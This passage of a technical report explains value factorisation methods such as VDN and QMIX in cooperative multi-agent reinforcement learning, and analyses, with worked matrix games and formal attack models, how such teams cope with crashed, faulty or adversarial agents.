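# Value factorisation and coordination graphs in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how they cope with a faulty or adversarial agent

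## Cooperative teams that learn one shared value

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act together for one common reward. Warehouse robots, the heating and cooling units of a large building, and the units on one side of a video game can form such a team. Each agent sees only part of the situation and controls only its own actions. Because the reward goes to the whole team, the agents have to learn the value of each combination of their actions, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team.

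Value factorisation deals with this growth by writing the team's value as a function of learned scores that each cover only one or a few agents. In the simplest versions each score depends on one agent's actions, while in a coordination graph some scores depend on the actions of two connected agents. Both rely on assumptions about what teammates will do, and a teammate with a broken sensor or under an attacker's control may not act as assumed.

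### The shared-reward task

Researchers usually model the task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, which no agent need see in full. Every agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ from its own set $A_i$, all at the same moment, and the choices together make up the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The environment pays the team one reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$. Each agent then receives an observation $o_i$ of its own, and a function $O(\mathbf{a}, s', \mathbf{o})$ gives the probability of every combination of observations. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, the model is complete:

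$$\langle n, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, \gamma \rangle$$

Apart from small differences of notation, this is the definition that Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses.

A single observation rarely determines the state, so each agent keeps a history $h_i$ of its past observations and actions. Its policy maps this history to its next action. The team's goal is to find policies, one per agent, that maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards.

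Solving a Dec-POMDP exactly is impractical for all but tiny problems, so practical methods approximate. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), a reposting of work from the early 2000s, studies the problem of deciding whether any joint policy earns at least a given amount in a given number of steps. If a single controller could see the whole state, the time needed to find the best policy would grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. For a Dec-POMDP, Amato describes the growth as essentially doubly exponential. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* that, without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can find the optimal policy in general.

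### Learning the joint action-value

Most of these approximations start from the joint action-value, the expected discounted team reward after a given joint action in a given situation:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid \mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{h},\ \mathbf{a}_t = \mathbf{a} \right]$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ contains the histories of all agents. A team that knew these values for optimal play could choose the joint action with the highest value, called the greedy joint action.

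Q-learning estimates the values from experience. After the team takes $\mathbf{a}$, receives reward $r$ and arrives at the new joint history $\mathbf{h}'$, the algorithm forms a one-step target and moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}'), \qquad Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \leftarrow Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) + \alpha \left[ y - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \right]$$

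For example, if the old estimate is 9, the reward is 2, the best next value is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is $2 + 0.99 \times 10 = 11.9$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises to 9.29. Deep Q-learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network and minimises the squared gap between target and estimate. It trains on stored past episodes and computes the target with an older copy of the network, because learning tends to be unstable otherwise.

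The maximum in the target values the next situation as if every agent will take its part in the greedy joint action from then on. It makes no allowance for a teammate that does something else.

A team that always took the greedy joint action would never discover anything better, so agents explore. Under the usual rule, $\epsilon$-greedy, each agent independently takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and its own best-looking action otherwise. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write out what this implies for the team. If each of $n$ agents has $k$ actions, a joint action that matches the greedy one for $m$ agents has probability

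$$\left( \frac{\epsilon}{k} \right)^{n-m} \left( 1 - \epsilon + \frac{\epsilon}{k} \right)^{m}$$

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses a typical schedule, lowering $\epsilon$ from 1.0 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps. Putting 0.05 into the formula for eight agents with six actions each (a calculation made here, not in either paper) gives a 71 per cent chance that all eight act greedily. Two particular agents switch to a particular pair of non-greedy actions, while the other six act greedily, about once in 18,600 steps. If the team can improve only when two agents change together, late exploration will seldom find the improvement.

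### Too many joint actions

Eight agents with six actions each have $6^8 = 1{,}679{,}616$ joint actions, and a ninth agent would raise the count to about ten million. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020) use a team of eight such agents to motivate their work in *Deep Coordination Graphs*. Every one-step target contains a maximum over all joint actions, so each update would require scanning about 1.7 million values. Without a way to generalise across joint actions, the team would also have to try each one in each situation to learn its value.

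One option is for each agent to run Q-learning by itself and treat its teammates as part of the environment. This makes the tables small, but each agent's environment keeps changing because its teammates are learning too. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) note in *QTRAN* that this approach is not guaranteed to converge, even with unlimited exploration. A single controller for the whole team avoids this problem, but it must still choose among the 1.7 million joint actions, and it needs fast, reliable communication for as long as the team operates.

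### Central training, separate execution

Factorisation methods mostly work between these extremes, using centralised training with decentralised execution. Amato traces the idea to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s and knows of no formal definition of it. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm may use anything available, including all the agents' histories, the true state, the shared reward and every agent's network. Once training ends, each agent acts on its own history alone, and no central component remains to detect faults in a teammate's observations, actions or messages.

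What each agent takes away from training is a utility $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, a learned score for its own actions, computed from its own history. During training a function $f$ combines the utilities into the joint action-value:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = f\big( Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, Q_n(h_n, a_n) \big)$$

In many methods, $f$ also takes central information such as the state. The methods differ mainly in which functions they allow for $f$. As Wang and colleagues explain, the shared reward supervises only $Q_{tot}$. Training passes the error in $Q_{tot}$ back through $f$ to adjust the utilities, so no agent receives a reward for its own contribution.

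A utility therefore only ranks an agent's actions and does not predict reward, though papers often call it an individual value function. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) insist on the word "utility" for this reason in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. For example, adding 100 to every entry of $Q_1$ does not change how agent 1 behaves.

### The IGM condition

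Separate choices are only safe if they add up to a good joint choice. Son and colleagues named the condition for this individual-global-max, or IGM. Utilities satisfy IGM for a joint action-value at joint history $\mathbf{h}$ when

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \Big( \arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n) \Big)$$

This means that the agents' individually best actions together form a best joint action. Eight agents can then find it by checking only six values each, 48 in all, and the same method gives the maximum in the one-step target.

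When actions tie for best, Baisero and colleagues require the set of best joint actions to equal the set of combinations of individually best actions. Tao and colleagues require only that every such combination be among the best joint actions, since $Q_{tot}$ may have more maxima than the utilities can represent. In a small example constructed for this report, two agents each choose left or right, and the team earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Utilities that favour left for both agents satisfy the looser condition. No utilities satisfy the strict one, because including both matches would require each agent's utilities for left and right to be equal, and the mismatches would then be included too.

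IGM relates the agents' utilities to the $Q_{tot}$ the team has learned, which may fit the true values poorly. This limit matters for how a team behaves under stress, because if the learned $Q_{tot}$ ranks the wrong joint action first, IGM ensures that the agents carry it out.

IGM also constrains only which joint action ranks best, not how the others rank. Baisero and colleagues show that under IGM every other joint action may fall short of the best by any amount, and that amount can vary widely between actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a related two-agent example in which utilities of 1 and 0 for each agent correctly identify the best entry of a payoff matrix, although no monotonic factorisation (one in which raising a utility never lowers the joint value) can reproduce the matrix. The order of the other joint actions does not affect what the team earns as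 long as every agent takes its greedy action, but once one agent deviates, the team is taking one of those other joint actions.

### A game with nine outcomes

For example, in a game from the QTRAN paper, two agents each choose once from A, B and C, and the team receives the payoff in the table.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
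| **Agent 1 plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The team's reward is 8 if both agents play A, −12 if exactly one does, and 0 otherwise. The game has only one step, so the one-step target is the reward itself and the payoff table is the true joint action-value. Son and colleagues trained on this game for 20,000 steps with $\epsilon = 1$, so both agents always acted at random and every cell came up equally often. Because each method sees every joint action, any errors it makes come from the form of its factorisation.

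IGM is easy to satisfy here. If each agent has a utility of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C (numbers chosen for this illustration), both pick A, and (A, A) is the best cell, as IGM requires. If agent 2 then leaves this plan and gets stuck on B, agent 1's best reply is B or C, for a payoff of 0. But agent 1's utilities, which satisfy IGM, still rank A first, so it picks the worst reply and the team gets −12.

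An agent does better by playing A only when its partner plays A with probability $p$ greater than 3/8 (derived here, not in the paper). This is because A earns $8p - 12(1-p) = 20p - 12$ on average, while B and C each earn $-12p$. A partner choosing uniformly at random plays A with probability 1/3, just below the threshold. Against such a partner, A averages −5.33 and B averages −4, so an agent that judges its actions by these averages avoids A, even though the best outcome requires both agents to play it. This is called relative overgeneralisation. B is also risky, since it pays −12 whenever the partner plays A. Factorisation methods differ considerably in how well they can represent this table.

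### Predator-prey and StarCraft

The predator-prey tasks spread the same dilemma over space and time. In the version by Son and colleagues, two or four predators move around a grid. The team earns 1 when at least two of them catch a prey together and loses 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 when one tries alone. Böhmer and colleagues built a harder version, with eight agents hunting eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Each agent sees a 5 × 5 window around itself and has six actions (four moves, staying put and catching), so the team has 1,679,616 joint actions. A joint catch earns 10, and a failed solo attempt brings a penalty that the experimenter sets at zero or more. With a harsh penalty, attacking a prey is much like playing A.

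The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, is the standard test in the field. Samvelyan and colleagues built it from small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where a separate learning agent controls each allied unit against an enemy army run by the game's scripted AI. In 2s3z, one of the 14 scenarios, each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots. A living unit has up to ten choices (four moves, stopping, or attacking one of five enemies), so the five allies have as many as 100,000 joint actions. The shared reward reflects damage dealt, enemies killed and victory, and researchers report the share of battles won. Agents see only within a fixed radius, and a teammate outside it looks the same as a dead one, so even in a team with no faulty agents, an agent can't tell whether a teammate it doesn't see is still fighting.

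Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) report in *SMACv2* that algorithms had reached near-perfect scores on most SMAC scenarios. They also trained teams whose agents saw only the time step and their own identity number. On 2s3z, with the learning method MAPPO, these teams did as well as teams with normal observations, and the approach failed entirely on only four of the 14 maps. It can work because the battles start the same way every time and vary little afterwards, so a memorised sequence of moves can win. Experiments that corrupt an agent's observations on such maps should therefore be interpreted with care, since a team might be unaffected only because it had learned to ignore its observations. The successor benchmark, also called SMACv2, randomises team composition and starting positions.

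Both kinds of task remain in use. Tao and colleagues tested on predator-prey and SMAC in 2026. Qu, Yeh and colleagues also used SMAC in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026), but they object that IGM has mostly been shown to succeed in games and grid worlds, and that its reliability is unclear where models are imperfect and execution is noisy. They added a simulation of heating and cooling control in buildings, which is closer to a real deployment than most tests of these methods.

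## What it means to tolerate a faulty agent

A team that uses value factorisation obtains the value of its greedy joint action only if every agent carries out its part. A fault can occur when an agent observes, acts or, in some teams, exchanges messages with others.

An input fault is a wrong observation. The agent's network works as trained, but it ranks the actions for a situation the agent isn't in. In an output fault, the agent executes the wrong action, for instance because a motor has jammed or an attacker has overwritten the command. A message fault is a wrong or missing message. It can arise only in teams that communicate while acting, such as agents on a coordination graph that pass messages to search for a joint action.

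Input faults often harm the team through the actions they cause. The attack in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) first uses reinforcement learning to find the victim's most harmful actions while the other agents' policies stay fixed. It then looks for a small change to the victim's observation that makes the victim's network choose one of these actions. Some harmful actions are hard to trigger with a small change, so one variant tries to avoid them in the first step. An attacker who controls the victim's actions directly doesn't have this problem. With equal knowledge and no limit on the number of changes, an agent's worst output fault is therefore at least as harmful as its worst input fault (an inference made here, not in the paper).

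Message faults don't fit under that bound, because one false sender can mislead several healthy agents. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, point out that messages are part of the receiver's input, so a message fault resembles an input fault. But the attacker doesn't need access to the receiver's own sensors, and the source is hard to trace because the sender keeps behaving normally. If an agent heads for the average of the GPS coordinates its teammates report, a single extreme report can pull it off course. Their attacker may rewrite fewer than half of an agent's incoming messages at each step, which means at most three of seven in a team of eight. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) studies attacks that alter only the messages one agent receives.

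### Random, stuck, absent and adversarial agents

Faulty agents also differ in how they behave. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studies crashed agents, which stand still in its grid-world test and act at random in its StarCraft tests. Teammates can learn to predict an agent that stands still, but not one that acts at random.

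*Model-Free Learning and Optimal Policy Design in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2023) treats an agent's complete departure from the system as the start of a new decision problem, with different states, actions, rewards and dynamics. In *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2024), a failed agent can no longer move, communicate or perceive, but its body stays on the map and can get in the way, as when a failed robot blocks a warehouse aisle. Two healthy agents may also lose contact if their link ran through the failed one.

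An adversarial agent does whatever harms the team most. Many papers call such an agent Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that keeps running but may behave arbitrarily. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) defines a Byzantine agent as one that can follow any policy and send each neighbour a different message, which covers both output and message faults. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) also models the healthy agents' uncertainty about which agents are Byzantine.

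The worst case is useful even when nobody is attacking, because a team's return under an agent's most harmful behaviour is a lower bound on its return under any other behaviour of that agent. However, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* that constant worst-case opposition makes agents too cautious, and they model random malfunctions as well as worst-case ones.

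How long a fault lasts also matters, and models differ on this. In Zhao and colleagues' model, each agent crashes with a fixed probability at the start of an episode and stays crashed until the end. In Shi and colleagues' model, the fault occurs at a random step. The attacker in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changes single actions, and the victim may act normally at the next step. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) assumes that an unknown group of agents remains compromised through every episode and can overwrite its own actions at any step.

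Most of this work concerns faults in deployment, after the healthy agents have finished learning. During training, one agent's wrong actions can also distort what the healthy agents learn, because the error in $Q_{tot}$ adjusts every agent's utility. Researchers also add simulated faults to training to prepare the team. Shi and colleagues found this difficult because the store of past experience fills up with many similar moments from before the faults, while the moments after them vary greatly.

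### The response gap

When one agent goes wrong, the team loses that agent's contribution, and it may lose more because the other agents keep following a plan that no longer fits. The following derivation, which is original to this report, separates the two losses.

Let $Q$ be the true joint action-value in some situation and $\mathbf{a}^*$ a best joint action. Write $\mathbf{a}^*_{-j}$ for the parts of $\mathbf{a}^*$ that belong to everyone except agent $j$. Suppose that agent $j$ plays $b$ while the others keep to the plan, and let $\mathbf{c}$ range over all combinations of the others' actions. The best the team could still do, given $b$, is $\max_{\mathbf{c}} Q(b, \mathbf{c})$. Subtracting this value from the loss and adding it back gives

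$$\underbrace{Q(\mathbf{a}^*) - Q(b, \mathbf{a}^*_{-j})}_{\text{loss}} = \underbrace{Q(\mathbf{a}^*) - \max_{\mathbf{c}} Q(b, \mathbf{c})}_{\text{unavoidable part}} + \underbrace{\max_{\mathbf{c}} Q(b, \mathbf{c}) - Q(b, \mathbf{a}^*_{-j})}_{\text{response gap}}$$

The unavoidable part is at least zero because no joint action beats $\mathbf{a}^*$. The response gap is at least zero because $\mathbf{a}^*_{-j}$ is one of the combinations that $\mathbf{c}$ ranges over.

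In the game with actions A, B and C that Son and colleagues use, suppose that both agents intend to play A but agent 2 plays B. The team gets −12 instead of 8, a loss of 20. If agent 1 had played its best reply to B, the team would have got 0. The unavoidable part of the loss is therefore $8 - 0 = 8$, and the response gap, which is due to the healthy agent, is $0 - (-12) = 12$, more than half of the total.

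Predator-prey has the same structure. If one of two predators beside a prey walks off and the other tries to catch it alone, the team misses the reward of 10 for a joint catch and incurs a penalty $p$, so the loss in immediate rewards is $10 + p$. The 10 is unavoidable because a lone predator can't make the catch. The response gap is $p$ because the healthy predator could have avoided the penalty by not trying.

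Sun and Wang use "response gap" differently, to mean how much better a team did against the attacks it met than it would have done against the worst possible attacks, summed over all episodes.

### What the healthy agents know

The split covers a single time step and describes a one-off fault, because $Q$ measures the return when every agent, including agent $j$, plays optimally afterwards. A permanent fault can cause a new loss at every step, and it lowers the value of later states.

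The split also assumes that the healthy agents have information they may not have. All agents choose at the same moment, so agent 1 normally can't see $b$ before it acts. The response gap is therefore the most that a better reply could save at that step, and how much the agents can actually save depends on what they know. The table shows this for the A/B/C game, with average payoffs calculated for this report.

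| How agent 2 chooses | Agent 1 plays A | Agent 1 replies as well as it can |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck on B, and agent 1 knows it | −12 | 0 |
| Uniformly at random | −5.33 | −4 |
| To do the most harm, without seeing agent 1's choice | −12 | −4.5 |
| To do the most harm, after seeing agent 1's choice | −12 | −12 |

Against a random partner, the response gap averages 8, since it is 0 when the partner plays A and 12 otherwise. But agent 1 can recover at most 1.33 of that gap, by avoiding A.

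The two adversarial rows differ only in what the attacker knows. An attacker who sees agent 1's choice can always force −12 by answering A with B and anything else with A. If the attacker must choose without seeing it, agent 1 can play A with probability 3/8 and B otherwise, which averages −4.5 whatever the attacker does. Sun and Wang prove more generally that, for teams under central control, some optimal policy is deterministic when the attackers see the planned joint action first, but randomising can be essential when they don't. Agents that always take their highest-utility action lose this protection because they never randomise.

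Healthy agents can still react later, through what they observe. In a StarCraft example from *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker disrupts one unit, and at the next step its teammates move to guard or heal it. The Wolfpack attack then targets these helpers. Shi and colleagues make reacting easier by marking each teammate in an agent's observation as normal, out of range or faulty. In one of their episodes, a predator carrying valuable resources fails at step 10. A teammate turns back and recovers the resources by step 24, and the two survivors catch the prey at step 50.

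The grid world of Zhao and colleagues has no such marker. Two agents have 20 steps to touch two buttons, and each sees only its own position. After training with QMIX, a widely used monotonic factorisation, each agent heads for the nearer button. If one agent crashes, the other touches its own button and then wanders, since it can't see that its partner is stuck. But the episode ends once the agents have touched both buttons, so if it is still running well after the partner should have arrived, the working agent could infer that something has probably gone wrong (an inference made here). Agents trained with simulated crashes did go on to the second button, even though they couldn't see their partner either.

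### Formal models of an attack

To train or test a team against an attacker, researchers have to specify what the attacker may see and change. Yuan and colleagues extend the Dec-POMDP with an attacker and a budget $K$, and call the result a limited policy adversary Dec-POMDP. The team chooses a joint action $\mathbf{a}^t$ at step $t$. The attacker sees the true state, this joint action and its remaining budget $k$, and sends a possibly different joint action $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}^t$ to the environment. Over an episode it must respect

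$$\sum_t \sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[ \tilde{a}_i^t \neq a_i^t \right] \leq K$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the attacker changed agent $i$'s action at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. The budget keeps the attacker from destroying the team completely.

Their attacker first chooses a victim, or nobody, and then makes the victim take the action with its lowest utility. When this action rule and the team's policy are fixed, choosing victims is a single-agent decision problem with state $(s, k)$ and the negated team reward, so standard deep reinforcement learning can solve it approximately. The lowest-utility rule is questionable for factorised teams, though, because IGM does not constrain how an agent's utilities rank the actions below its best one. The lowest-utility action therefore need not be the most harmful, and the attack may understate the worst case.

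Lee and colleagues use the same model in their Wolfpack paper but count attacks differently. Their budget falls by one for every attacked step, however many agents the attacker changes. Altering three agents in one step therefore uses three units of the budget in the original model and one in theirs. The two counts are the same when the attacker changes one agent per step, but for group attacks an equal $K$ doesn't mean an equal amount of interference. Their attacker also minimises $Q_{tot}$ instead of the victim's own utility.

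Mguni and colleagues can restrict faults with a penalty instead of a fixed limit. In each state, a learned "switcher" chooses which agent malfunctions, if any, and incurs a penalty $c$ each time, so it learns to cause malfunctions where the damage outweighs the penalty. As $c$ approaches zero, the switcher can benefit from malfunctions in every state, and the team may become overcautious again.

A joint attacker can combine input and output faults. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), each step runs through the following chain:

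$$\mathbf{o}_t \xrightarrow{\ f_{adv}\ } \tilde{\mathbf{o}}_t \xrightarrow{\ \pi\ } \hat{\mathbf{a}}_t \xrightarrow{\ \pi_{adv}\ } \tilde{\mathbf{a}}_t$$

The observation attacker $f_{adv}$ distorts what the agents see, and the team's policy $\pi$ picks an intended joint action from the distorted observations. The action attacker $\pi_{adv}$, which knows the true state, then decides which joint action the environment receives. The paper calls this a joint-adversarial Dec-POMDP and proves that, for fixed attackers, the team's value is the same as in an ordinary Dec-POMDP with altered observations, transitions and rewards. Any method for training ordinary teams, including factorisation, can therefore train a team against a known attacker.

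Conversely, as *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) explains, if the team's policy is fixed, a single adversarial agent faces a one-agent problem with partial observations, and several adversaries face a Dec-POMDP of their own. When both sides adapt, neither simplification applies and the problem becomes a game. Mguni and colleagues prove that their version of this game has a unique minimax value, a return that the team can guarantee and the attacker can keep the team from exceeding. The proof uses assumptions that don't carry over directly to deep networks.

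### Robustness and resilience

A team may hold up well during a disturbance and still recover badly from it. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers often use "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably, and give each a definition:

$$J^{robust}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\, \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi, u}\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \right], \qquad J^{resilience}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\, \mathbb{E}_{s_u}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ \sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \right]$$

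For robustness, the team starts normally and the disturbance $u$ affects it as it acts. For resilience, the team starts at time $t_u$ in the state $s_u$ that the disturbance left, and faces no further disturbance. In their example of a city's power grid, robustness includes staying stable through sensor noise and voltage fluctuations, and resilience includes restoring power after an earthquake causes a blackout.

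A team can have either quality without the other. Li and colleagues describe teams that recover from many unusual starting states but fail under lasting noise, because small errors keep pushing them towards the wrong action. Other teams cope with lasting noise but can't recover from an unusual state, often because they saw few such states in training.

Both definitions average over disturbances, so a policy can score well even if a rare fault ruins the team. Sun and Wang instead score a policy by its return under the worst overwriting that the compromised agents could choose.

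Under these definitions, a team that reorganises around a permanently faulty agent shows robustness, since the disturbance never ends. A single changed action tests both qualities, because the team must first limit the damage at the attacked step and then continue from the resulting state.

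## Sums and monotonic mixing: VDN and QMIX

The simplest way to build a joint action-value from utilities is to add them. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, did this with value-decomposition networks, or VDN:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

QMIX replaces VDN's sum with a more flexible function that still never decreases when an agent's utility increases. Both methods satisfy IGM because of this monotonicity, which also determines how a healthy agent responds to a faulty or adversarial teammate.

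### VDN adds the utilities

In VDN, each agent has a recurrent network that outputs a utility for every action. VDN sums the utilities of the agents' chosen actions with equal weight, so backpropagating the error in the total sends every agent the same error signal.

Sunehag and colleagues wanted to avoid what they call the lazy agent problem. When a single controller learned for two agents, sometimes one agent found a useful policy and the other became inactive, because its exploration hindered the first agent and lowered the team's reward. In their two-player maze tasks, VDN learned much better than either a single controller or independent learners.

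VDN satisfies IGM because each term of the sum depends on one agent's action only:

$$\max_{\mathbf{a}} \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \sum_i \max_{a_i} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

VDN satisfies even the strict version of IGM, since a joint action maximises the sum only if each agent's action maximises its own term. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) points out that VDN scales well for the same reason, because the algorithm computes the target with a separate maximum for each agent.

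A sum of per-agent values can be exactly right if the reward itself splits into parts that each depend on one agent's observation and action, and if each agent's history says enough about its own part. Many tasks don't meet these conditions. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) gives a game, with the actions renamed here, in which Y is worth 1 more than X if the partner plays X, and 7 more if the partner plays Y.

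| | Agent 2 plays X | Agent 2 plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays X** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays Y** | 1 | 8 |

In a sum, an agent's switch from X to Y must add the same amount whichever action the other agent takes. The closest sum, if all four cells count equally, gives −1.5 for X/X, 2.5 for the two mixed cells and 6.5 for Y/Y. It still ranks Y/Y first but undervalues it, which can mislead the team at an earlier step. Rashid and colleagues tested this by letting agent 1 first choose between this game and one that always pays 7. After 5,000 episodes of random play, VDN valued Y/Y at 6.51 and chose the game that pays 7. QMIX learned the correct value of 8 and chose the better game.

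### QMIX mixes them monotonically

QMIX is a monotonic factorisation, so its joint value satisfies

$$Q_{tot} = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every agent } i$$

Its agent networks resemble those of VDN. They take in the current observation and the agent's last action, and they output utilities. A small second network, the mixing network, then combines the utilities $\mathbf{q}$ of the chosen actions:

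$$Q_{tot} = \mathbf{w}_2(s)^{\top}\, \sigma\big( W_1(s)\, \mathbf{q} + \mathbf{b}_1(s) \big) + b_2(s), \qquad W_1(s) \ge 0,\ \ \mathbf{w}_2(s) \ge 0$$

The function $\sigma$ is increasing, and all the weights that multiply utilities are non-negative, so raising a utility can't lower the result. The biases $\mathbf{b}_1$ and $b_2$ may have either sign.

The mixing network's weights come from separate networks, called hypernetworks, which take the global state as input and use absolute values to keep the weights non-negative. Feeding the state straight into the mixing network would force the joint value to be monotonic in the state as well, whereas hypernetworks let the state affect the joint value in any way. The mixing network and the hypernetworks are needed only during training.

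Monotonic mixing satisfies IGM because switching an agent to its highest-utility action never lowers the joint value. Starting from any joint action, we can switch each agent in turn until all have their individually best actions, and the value never drops along the way. Since the starting point was arbitrary, no joint action has a higher value than this combination. Some of the weights may be zero, in which case other joint actions can tie for best, so QMIX guarantees only the looser version of IGM.

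On SMAC, QMIX had the highest average win rate of the methods that Rashid and colleagues compared, but apparently not because of its non-linear mixing. They plotted the trained mixing functions on two maps and found them close to linear at nearly all time steps. A variant with two linear layers recovered most of QMIX's advantage, which they attribute to the mixing's dependence on the state and to the easier optimisation that a second layer brings. If the mixing is linear, an agent's gain from switching actions is the same whatever its teammates do at that moment. The plots show learned values, which could be wrong, but the high win rates suggest that same-step dependence between agents matters little on those maps.

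### A best reply to any fault

Monotonic values have a consequence for faults that follows from the same argument as IGM (the proof is given here and doesn't come from the papers). Suppose that the true joint action-value is monotonic in the utilities, and let $\bar{a}_i$ be agent $i$'s greedy action. Agent $j$ fails and plays some action $b$. Whatever actions $c_i$ the other agents consider,

$$f_s\big(Q_j(b), \{Q_i(c_i)\}_{i \ne j}\big) \ \le\ f_s\big(Q_j(b), \{Q_i(\bar{a}_i)\}_{i \ne j}\big)$$

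because $Q_i(\bar{a}_i)$ is at least as large as $Q_i(c_i)$ for every healthy agent and $f_s$ never falls when a utility rises. The left side is the value of an arbitrary reply to $b$, and the right side is the value of carrying on with the plan. The plan is therefore a best reply, and the response gap is zero.

The proof holds whether agent $j$ plays $b$ because of a jammed motor, a corrupted observation or an attacker who has seen everyone else's planned action. It also holds when several agents fail at once. In game theory, an action that is a best reply to everything the others might do is called dominant, and randomising has no advantage over it.

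The game with X and Y has such values. If agent 2 gets stuck on X, the team earns 1 instead of 8. If agent 1 also switched to X, the team would earn 0, so the entire loss of 7 points is unavoidable.

The proof and the response gap both cover only a teammate who recovers at once, so a permanent fault is a harder case. In the two-button grid world of Zhao and colleagues, heading for the nearer button is right if the partner is about to reach the other one. If the partner has crashed permanently, the value of each move changes and the old utilities are no longer accurate.

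### What a single ranking can't express

The proof applies only when the true values are monotonic, and in many tasks they aren't. Rashid and colleagues change one entry of their game so that X/X gives a reward of 2 instead of 0. Each agent's best reply is then to match the other's action. If agent 2 fails and plays X while agent 1 continues to play Y, the team receives 1 when it could have received 2, a response gap of 1.

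QMIX can't represent this. Its closest fit, weighting the four cells equally, gives 8 for Y/Y and 4/3 for each of the others. The team still plays Y/Y, so the model is good enough as long as nobody fails. But agent 1 has one ranking of its actions for each history, with Y above X, which can't depend on what agent 2 does at the same moment. A monotonic model therefore can't express the rule "if my partner fails, do something else" within a time step.

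It can express the rule one step later, if the fault shows up in the healthy agent's history. SMAC agents, for example, observe the last actions of allies within their field of view. A utility network could learn to rank an agent's actions differently after the agent observes an ally acting oddly, if training included such cases.

The learned $Q_{tot}$ of a VDN or QMIX team is monotonic by construction, so using it to compute the response gap when testing a trained team always gives zero, however large the true gap is.

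### Fitting a sum to the A/B/C game

The A/B/C game (8 if both agents play A, −12 if exactly one does, 0 otherwise) is much further from monotonic than the small games above. With all nine cells counted equally, the closest sum gives each cell its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. The row and column averages are −5.33 for A and −4 for B and C, and the overall average is −4.44. This gives the following fit (calculated here).

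| VDN's values | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | −6.22 | −4.89 | −4.89 |
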